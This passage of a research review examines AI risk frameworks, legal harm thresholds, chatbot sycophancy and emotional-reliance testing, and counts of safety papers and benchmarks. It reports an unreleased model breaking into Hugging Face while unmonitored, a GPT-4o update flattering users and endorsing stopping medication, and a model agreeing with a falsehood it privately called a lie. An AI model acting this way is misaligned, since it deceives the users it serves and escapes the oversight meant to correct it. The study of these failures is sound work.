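OpenAI also kept in force the older Preparedness Framework, which it had written for itself. OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and described the new document as applying relevant parts of it. However, only the new document, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators, lists manipulation. Meta's case is another hint that law made the difference. Meta declined to sign the European code in 2025, and the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control but not manipulation. The evidence about Google DeepMind is less clear. The company added manipulation two months after the code came out, but Flynn and colleagues attributed the change to the company's own research.

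### What counts as a single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table compares how large a harm must be to meet each document's threshold.

| | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Must it be one event? |
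|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No, but the harm must be immediate or irremediable |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes, "a single incident" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes, "a single incident" |
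| New York, RAISE Act as first passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | Not stated |

New York's legislature later replaced most of the text in the last row with wording modeled on California's. European law sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk.

The Californian threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by a factor of at least 20 for deaths and 100 for money. In principle it should therefore cover many more harms. But the law counts only harm from one incident, and only if the model did one of a few things: gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. (OpenAI's version mentions deaths and leaves out injuries, although it gives the figures only as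 an example of severe harm.)

In an invented example, hiring software wrongly rejects 100,000 people a year, and each loses $20,000 in pay. The losses total $2 billion a year, twice the Californian threshold, but no single incident costs more than $20,000. If the threshold omitted the words "single incident" and counted lost pay as lost property, the software would reach it in six months. It would still take a century to reach $200 billion, the minimum implied by "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's framework.

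The same rule applies to deaths. California's law would count a nerve agent attack that killed 60 people if a model had given the attacker expert help, but if 60 users of one chatbot killed themselves over a year, each death would be a separate incident. A lawyer might argue that releasing a faulty model is one incident however many people it hurts, but the law's list of qualifying acts would probably defeat that argument too.

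Legislators had practical reasons for this wording. Investigators can usually establish what caused one disaster, but it is very hard to tell whether a chatbot contributed to any particular suicide among hundreds of millions of users. Other laws already deal with discrimination and defective products. A company also needs to know what its framework must cover, and "50 deaths in a single incident" is much clearer than the "pattern of losses" that Koopman and Widen wanted car engineers to count. But these laws don't require developers to look for such patterns, so the evidence that would justify a wider definition is less likely to exist.

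### Exceptions and revisions

Two of the twelve developers in METR's count named discrimination in their frontier frameworks. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips as well as models, listed discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, included unlawful discrimination among the harms its models' output could cause. Its customers use models for work such as sorting applications and can be sued over the results, so Cohere may have started from the losses its customers feared. The two companies show that a frontier framework can include a social harm and remain manageable.

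The larger developers have so far revised their lists mostly within the existing categories. In April 2026, for example, Google DeepMind began tracking less severe harms but added no new kinds of harm. It introduced "tracked capability levels" to catch harm that is significant but not severe, and set them for weapons and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation.

OpenAI announced a bigger change in August 2026, a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two reasons for it. OpenAI's new model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It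 now requires monitoring of its most capable models during training, which takes about 20 percent more computing.

These events are good evidence for having a short list of categories. Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, when it was still hypothetical that a model could break into another company, so OpenAI had a defined level at which to stop and check. The events also show that a well-chosen category doesn't help much if nobody is monitoring the model.

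In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, still using the 2025 framework. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published the replacement. Both reasons it gave for the rewrite concerned hacking, so neither requires it to bring back persuasion or add harms that build up slowly.

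## Chatbots, 2025–2026: flattery and emotional reliance become tested failures

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of telling the truth. Researchers had been measuring it for years by April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT because of it.

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined choices that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. The researchers described each pair with 23 features and fitted a statistical model to find which features made people prefer an answer. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs. Most early tests of sycophancy asked a single factual question, but *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) extended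 them to five-turn conversations.

Emotional reliance is harder to study because it develops in the user rather than in the text. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

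People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused the drop.

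The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. For the same amount of use, people who talked to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did.

For a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, including one to detect signs that a user depended on the model for emotional support. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. OpenAI therefore had a rough tool for detecting dependence before the events of April 2025, but did not use it to decide whether to release a model.

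### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them. The programmer Simon Willison reposted an example in which ChatGPT described a joke business selling excrement on a stick as "genius". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports, including one of ChatGPT endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

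OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the checks before the release.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
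| Expert testers | What the model was like to talk to | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not cover sycophancy |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no release test for it. It released the update because users in a trial liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The safety tests mostly covered deliberate misuse, but this update put satisfied users at risk. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because a flattering model would do well on what it measured.

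Ten days before the update, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which Georgetown Law's brief counts among the warning signs. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have helped, because it rated how well a model could change people's minds, and the problem with this model was that it agreed with what they already thought.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems of personality and behavior as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good.

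### How training on approval produces flattery

In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

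Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a bad business plan (the numbers are invented). A frank answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.6 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total reward, then:

- the frank answer earns 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w* = 0.8 − 0.2*w*
- the flattering answer earns 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Training favors the frank answer until *w* reaches 0.4, and the flattering answer after that. Several changes could each leave *w* below 0.4 on their own but push it above 0.4 together. OpenAI believes roughly this happened, since each change had looked beneficial by itself.

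People seem to reward flattery even when it comes with worse advice. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. Yet they rated the model's answers more highly than a franker model's, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

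Later research casts some doubt on the idea that human approval is the main cause of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that human preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers developers use earlier in training.

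These results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation for one update. Customers who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may want something different from people paid to compare answers. The closest match to those customers in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data is probably Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. When its users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favor of agreement rose to 23.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that inserting a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI had suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. It has given only a general account of the update, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

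### Lawsuits and laws

In October 2024, the mother of the fourteen-year-old who had died after months with a Character.AI persona sued the company. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records, reports that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled, and the case formally ended in October 2026 without a trial. As of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

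OpenAI faced similar suits. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. Florida's attorney general sued it in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

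The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, defines companion chatbots partly as "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", as quoted in Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Its requirements are more conventional. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person might be misled, and refer users who mention suicide to crisis services. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar requirements, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

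MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists states that require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI. The reminder may interrupt a long session, but a person can know that a chatbot is artificial and still depend on it. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses dependence more directly by restricting "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors. A legal summary quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives building romantic bonds as an example.

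### Emotional reliance joins the release tests

OpenAI deployed a new version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT on October 3, 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published later that month, explains the update and covers psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance. For each problem, OpenAI wrote a taxonomy describing what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. Emotional reliance meant exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and did not include talking to ChatGPT for comfort. If a user says they prefer AI to real people, for example, the model should be kind but encourage contact with people. With the taxonomy, graders could assess how the model handled emotional reliance by checking its replies, even though the condition develops in the user.

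More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, gave feedback or rated replies. When several of them judged the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time if half the replies were desirable. The taxonomy is therefore usable, but a small difference between two models' scores could easily reflect who graded them.

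OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it had reported that spring in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are overattached, and a classifier finds 90 percent of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

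OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies, before and after the update, that did not break the company's policy.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. Its score doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encouraged dependence. The company also trained the new model using the same taxonomies, and another language model did the grading.

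Clinicians found a smaller improvement. In 507 replies from difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they counted 42 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, while failures in the automatic test fell by 95 percent. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so a comparison with GPT-4o should, if anything, have shown a larger fall. The clinicians and the automatic grader judged different conversations, but the gap suggests the clinicians were stricter.

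Emotional reliance would not have met the five criteria of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI added it to its ordinary safety tests, which also cover harassment and hate. With its next release, GPT-5.1, OpenAI confirmed that the test was part of its safety review before deployment. The addendum gives no score below which OpenAI would withhold a model.

### What a good reply can't show

OpenAI's tests include conversations with many turns, but they still grade the model's output. Someone could talk to ChatGPT for two hours every night and get only warm, honest replies that suggest calling a friend. Every reply would pass, but the test couldn't show whether the person had stopped calling friends, even if it were run on a thousand more conversations.

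*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Detecting it requires observing the same person more than once. OpenAI could do this for at least some of the signs, because Phang and colleagues had already tracked the behavior of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months.

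Researchers have meanwhile made tests of replies more specific. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of emotional dependence that checks whether a model claims to have feelings about the user, asks for secrets or undermines the user's other relationships. It scored ten models in conversations with adults and with teenagers. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses interactive conversations instead of fixed ones and is meant to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. Role-play models ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive.

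### Flattery in longer conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for sycophancy in real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

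It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the advice conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typical failures were agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

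Anthropic suggested that pressure from users was part of the reason. The sycophancy rate was 18 percent when people pushed back against Claude and 9 percent when they didn't. People pushed back in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 15 percent elsewhere. But at those rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided stories.

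Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations containing this kind of pressure. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The test continued real conversations in which earlier models had already given in, which is a hard starting point. Choosing such conversations also means some of the improvement may be luck, because a model that failed once might do better on a second try. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't say how much of the change came from the new training data, and that transcripts don't show what people did afterwards.

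*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models give in to a mistaken user who keeps arguing. One language model played the user, making a new argument at each turn for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions assumed something false, and another assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false or stereotyped claim.

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
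|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

A five-turn test would have missed a large share of these failures. The figures for false claims include the 2 to 8 percent of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge and may have favored its own answers, though a human checker agreed with 88 percent of its verdicts in a sample.

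In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that they detect metal but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn, even though it described agreeing as a lie in its written reasoning. Few people would argue for that long about traffic lights, but someone might about a grievance or a delusion.

### Following people for a month or a year

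*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how a chatbot's manner affects attachment. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute adjusted one model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment let them measure the effect of warmth, whereas the OpenAI and MIT trial could not measure the effect of heavy use.

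In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of conversations brought no clear benefit to psychological or social health. These results support OpenAI's admission that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, since a rating after one conversation would have overstated how much people liked the warm versions in the long run.

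*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy use had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. Someone one standard deviation above average in early use scored only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being through continued use. The researchers measured later chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so they could not tell which had changed first.

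Other trials have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app over six weeks, and loneliness fell faster among its users than in a control group. There is fairly strong evidence that a warm manner makes people more attached to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that this attachment usually makes their lives worse. Whether it does probably depends on the product and on how much people use it.

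### Why the tests changed

Research alone can't explain why OpenAI added these tests in 2025. The 2023 study had already shown that people's choices could reward a model for agreeing with them, and any developer could use the public sycophancy tests. OpenAI also had classifiers for dependence, but it said in May 2025 that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

The public failure is the most convincing explanation for why sycophancy became a tested problem. Within a week of withdrawing the update, and long before any state sued, OpenAI said it was adding the missing tests. Earlier research still mattered, because without it the company would first have had to work out how to measure the problem. Anthropic's study also shows that a company can look for sycophancy without first having to withdraw a model.

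The cause is less clear for emotional reliance. The October tests came six months after the update and two months after the parents' lawsuit. California's legislature had already passed its bill, and the governor signed it ten days after OpenAI deployed the improved model. Any of these could have hurried the company. The state lawsuits of 2026 came too late to have caused the change. In its announcement, OpenAI described its work with clinicians and didn't mention litigation, but a company defending itself in court would have good reason not to. Internal documents might show what mattered most. The Character.AI settlement ended one case that could have made a company's records public, but the suits against OpenAI may still do so.

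## What gets published and tested: counts from 2020 to 2026

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy until an update to ChatGPT went wrong, but one company's practice is weak evidence about a whole field. If definitions of safety affect what researchers study and what developers test, the effect should appear in large counts of papers, benchmarks and developers' reports. Several groups have made such counts, and others have compared lists of risks with the harms reported in the news.

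### Sorting 69,290 papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) collected the papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language technology and three cover ethics. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro expected to find that safety research had little to do with harm to Black people, and they set out which results would contradict this.

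The collection held 69,290 papers with usable abstracts, too many for two people to read, so a DeepSeek language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. A newer version of the model then checked the 8,374 safety and ethics papers with a longer prompt and dropped those that treated safety or ethics as a minor topic, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

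Silva defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The definition came largely from frontier developers' frameworks, whose severe-harm thresholds exclude most social harm. Ethics research meant work on harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

By this count, safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same years, so safety's share of papers is a better measure. It rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent, and safety overtook it in 2025.

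| What the abstract describes | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 38% | 2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21% | 4% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Any harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |

Few of the safety papers also addressed the catastrophes described in developers' frameworks. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about scheming and deception (14), dangerous capabilities (11), control of models that might work against their developers (2) or biological risk (1). Almost three quarters were about interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming, or training models to behave as intended.

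The figure of 28 is reasonable for these conferences but not for the whole field, because Silva left out preprints, workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Developers and groups such as METR publish many of their tests of dangerous abilities in their own reports, so the count misses them. Each paper was also counted under only one main topic, so a paper on tricking a model into giving weapons advice would probably have counted as red-teaming.

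### How the definitions shaped the result

The gap between 11 and 78 percent follows partly from the definitions. Silva used "ethics" to mean research on harm to people, so it is unsurprising that most ethics abstracts mentioned such harm. For safety papers, a general reference to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk did not count as harm to people, so a paper about preventing a pandemic could have been among the 89 percent that mentioned none.

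Within safety research, 22 percent of abstracts on red-teaming mentioned harm to people, compared with 2 percent of abstracts on interpretability. The overall share rose only slightly as the field grew, from 10.6 percent in 2020–22 to 11.3 percent in 2023–25.

The classification also counted papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless they studied it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. Silva acknowledged that this rule made the claim "race research is classified as ethics" partly true by construction, and added measures that did not depend on the class. Race was a substantial topic in 254 papers. Only three of them described the racial harm in safety terms, and no safety abstract named Black communities. Of the 254, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, although those conferences published 2.5 percent of all the papers. Even studies of harm done by safety measures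 used the vocabulary of bias, including the 2021 experiment in which detoxified models wrote worse African American English.

These results are stronger evidence because the same definitions could have produced different results. They still describe how researchers present their work, and someone who wants to publish at an ethics conference has good reason to use its terms. Silva coded for race only in papers already classed as safety or ethics, and would have missed papers that discussed it only in the main text.

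Some of the growth in the safety count may come from the classification rules. Under Silva's rules, attacks on image classifiers counted as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. The safety count would therefore have risen as researchers switched from image classifiers to language models, even if their work stayed much the same.

A different definition of safety would have produced a very different set of papers. Roytburg and Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences, but counted robustness and explainability as safety. Of the 1,882 papers they labeled as safety that were also in Silva's dataset, Silva's method classified only 27 percent as safety. But the two studies agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers.

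The labels are fairly reliable. Silva had a second language model, from Google, repeat the labeling on samples, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for whether an abstract mentioned harm to people, but only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study. Where the models disagreed, one of the two authors made the final decision, siding with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so mistakes the models shared would have gone unnoticed.

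### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had been co-authors.

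Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people of the same kind. It came to 83.1 percent. For comparison, 1,233 of the authors had papers with only safety terms and 1,003 had papers with only ethics terms. If these people had paired up at random, the expected figure would be

(1,233 ÷ 2,236)² + (1,003 ÷ 2,236)² ≈ 0.50,

or about half. The preference for one's own side is therefore strong. But the other 2,328 authors, just over half of the network, had used terms from both lists, so the division is less clean than 83 percent suggests.

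To find people who connect the two fields, Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 percent of authors accounted for 58.0 percent of these chains, and Roytburg and Miller called the connection extremely fragile. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration would therefore exist without any divide between the fields, because it comes from a few people who have a great many co-authors.

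Their last measure was how many pairs of researchers a chain of at most five links could connect.

| Pair | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| A safety researcher and an ethics researcher | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

If the labels had been shuffled, 21.5 percent of the pairs joining a safety researcher and an ethics researcher would have been connected. This is more than the actual share, so the two fields are somewhat separate. Yet a typical ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from elsewhere in ethics. This looks more like one fairly dense group and one scattered group than two closed ones. When Roytburg and Miller allowed connections of up to seven links, the separation was no longer statistically significant.

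Counting co-authorships also misses people who read and use each other's work. But co-authorship is still relevant to testing, because a safety team with nobody who studies discrimination is less likely to think of a test for it or to know which existing tests are good.

### Inside 210 safety benchmarks

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) defined safety much more broadly than Silva, as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The 210 benchmarks they reviewed therefore included tests for bias and toxicity as well as for jailbreaks. They read each benchmark to see what it could detect and how it was scored.

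| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only for known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Reduces the result mainly or entirely to pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes between degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |

The definition that Yu and colleagues used was broad enough to include tests for cumulative and relational harm, but the single-turn benchmarks would miss both kinds of harm, so widening a definition is evidently not enough to get such tests built.

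Few benchmarks score severity, which is surprising because frontier frameworks select risks by how many people they could kill. A pass/fail benchmark may count an insult and a usable recipe for poison as one failure each. Of the 36 benchmarks that graded severity, only 14 included a principled reason for their grades. FMEA's scores from 1 to 10 are crude, but they at least make a team consider how failures differ in severity.

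A failure rate also doesn't measure how often dangerous situations come up. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 5 percent of the prompts in a test. Users of the first make such requests in one in 1,000 conversations, and users of the second in one in 10,000. Over a million conversations, the first would fail about 50 times and the second about five. Yu and colleagues made a similar calculation with estimates of real use and found that systems with similar scores could differ in risk by roughly a factor of ten.

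The AIR 2024 benchmark covered a wide range of risks but tested them narrowly. Its developers drew its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The most complete of three earlier benchmarks covered 71 percent of these categories, leaving out, among other things, discrimination against protected groups and automated decisions about people. AIR 2024 included the missing categories, but it still judged a model by its answers to single prompts.

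Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind described this problem in a 2023 review of safety evaluations. They separated three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects institutions and society. They found few evaluations beyond the first layer, and few for images, sound or video. The newer companion-chatbot tests reach the second layer by examining long conversations, but usually with a simulated user.

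### What developers report

A benchmark has little effect if developers don't run it or don't report the results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental effects, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

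For each impact, a report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand what the developers did. Reporting by developers averaged 0.77, while reporting by third parties averaged 2.64.

That comparison is too harsh on developers. A developer's report scored 0 for every impact it omitted. But Reuel and colleagues found the third-party studies largely by searching for the seven impacts, and a paper found by searching for evaluations of bias is very unlikely to score 0 on bias. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a thorough account of a bad test would get a 3.

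Changes in developers' own reports are better evidence. Reports for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 on environmental costs, while those for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The companies in the two quarters were partly different, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they followed individual developers from one model to the next. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest.

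To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One person from a company said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay." Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies therefore reported nothing. A third complained that designing new evaluation methods took an enormous amount of time.

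Reuel and colleagues attributed gaps in reporting on privacy and labor to difficulty, and gaps on environmental costs to a decision not to report. Their evidence suggests that the gaps for most impacts come partly from both causes.

| Impact | Signs of real difficulty | Signs of a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | Some computing providers won't disclose where their data centers are, which affects the estimate | Developers used to report them |
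| Bias | It depends heavily on how people use the model | Meta used to report it in detail, and outsiders still test for it |
| Privacy | Reliable methods are lacking | Little direct evidence in the interviews |
| Labeling and moderation work | Workers' experiences are hard to turn into a score | A developer can find out how many people it hired, where, and at what pay |

The argument that developers are choosing not to report is strongest for environmental costs, because they still know how to measure electricity use. Leaving out labor is harder to excuse than Reuel and colleagues suggest. Only about 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned it, and a sentence on workers' pay and location requires no new method. If a contractor employs the workers, the developer can ask the contractor for those details.

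Sensitive content got the most consistent attention from both developers and outsiders. Interviewees said that it was easier to define than the other impacts, and that companies feared vile output would damage their reputations. One interviewee said companies generally run evaluations if they help sell the product or affect business results, "or if regulation forces us." Ten interviewees are too few to represent an industry, and none of the interviews establishes what a particular company decided, but they suggest that some gaps in evaluation have causes that aren't technical.

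### Comparing lists with events

Another way to judge a list of risks is to compare it with what has gone wrong. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, starts with model cards, the descriptions developers post alongside their models. In July 2024 the platform Hugging Face had about 461,000 of them. Some 64,000 had a section on risks, but about 53,000 of those still contained the template's placeholder text. Around 2 percent of all the cards described any risk.

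The researchers used a language model to extract the risks from these cards, then removed duplicates by hand, which left 2,863. They compared the risks that developers listed with the 967 in the AI risk repository, which come from researchers' classifications, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database.

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
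| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
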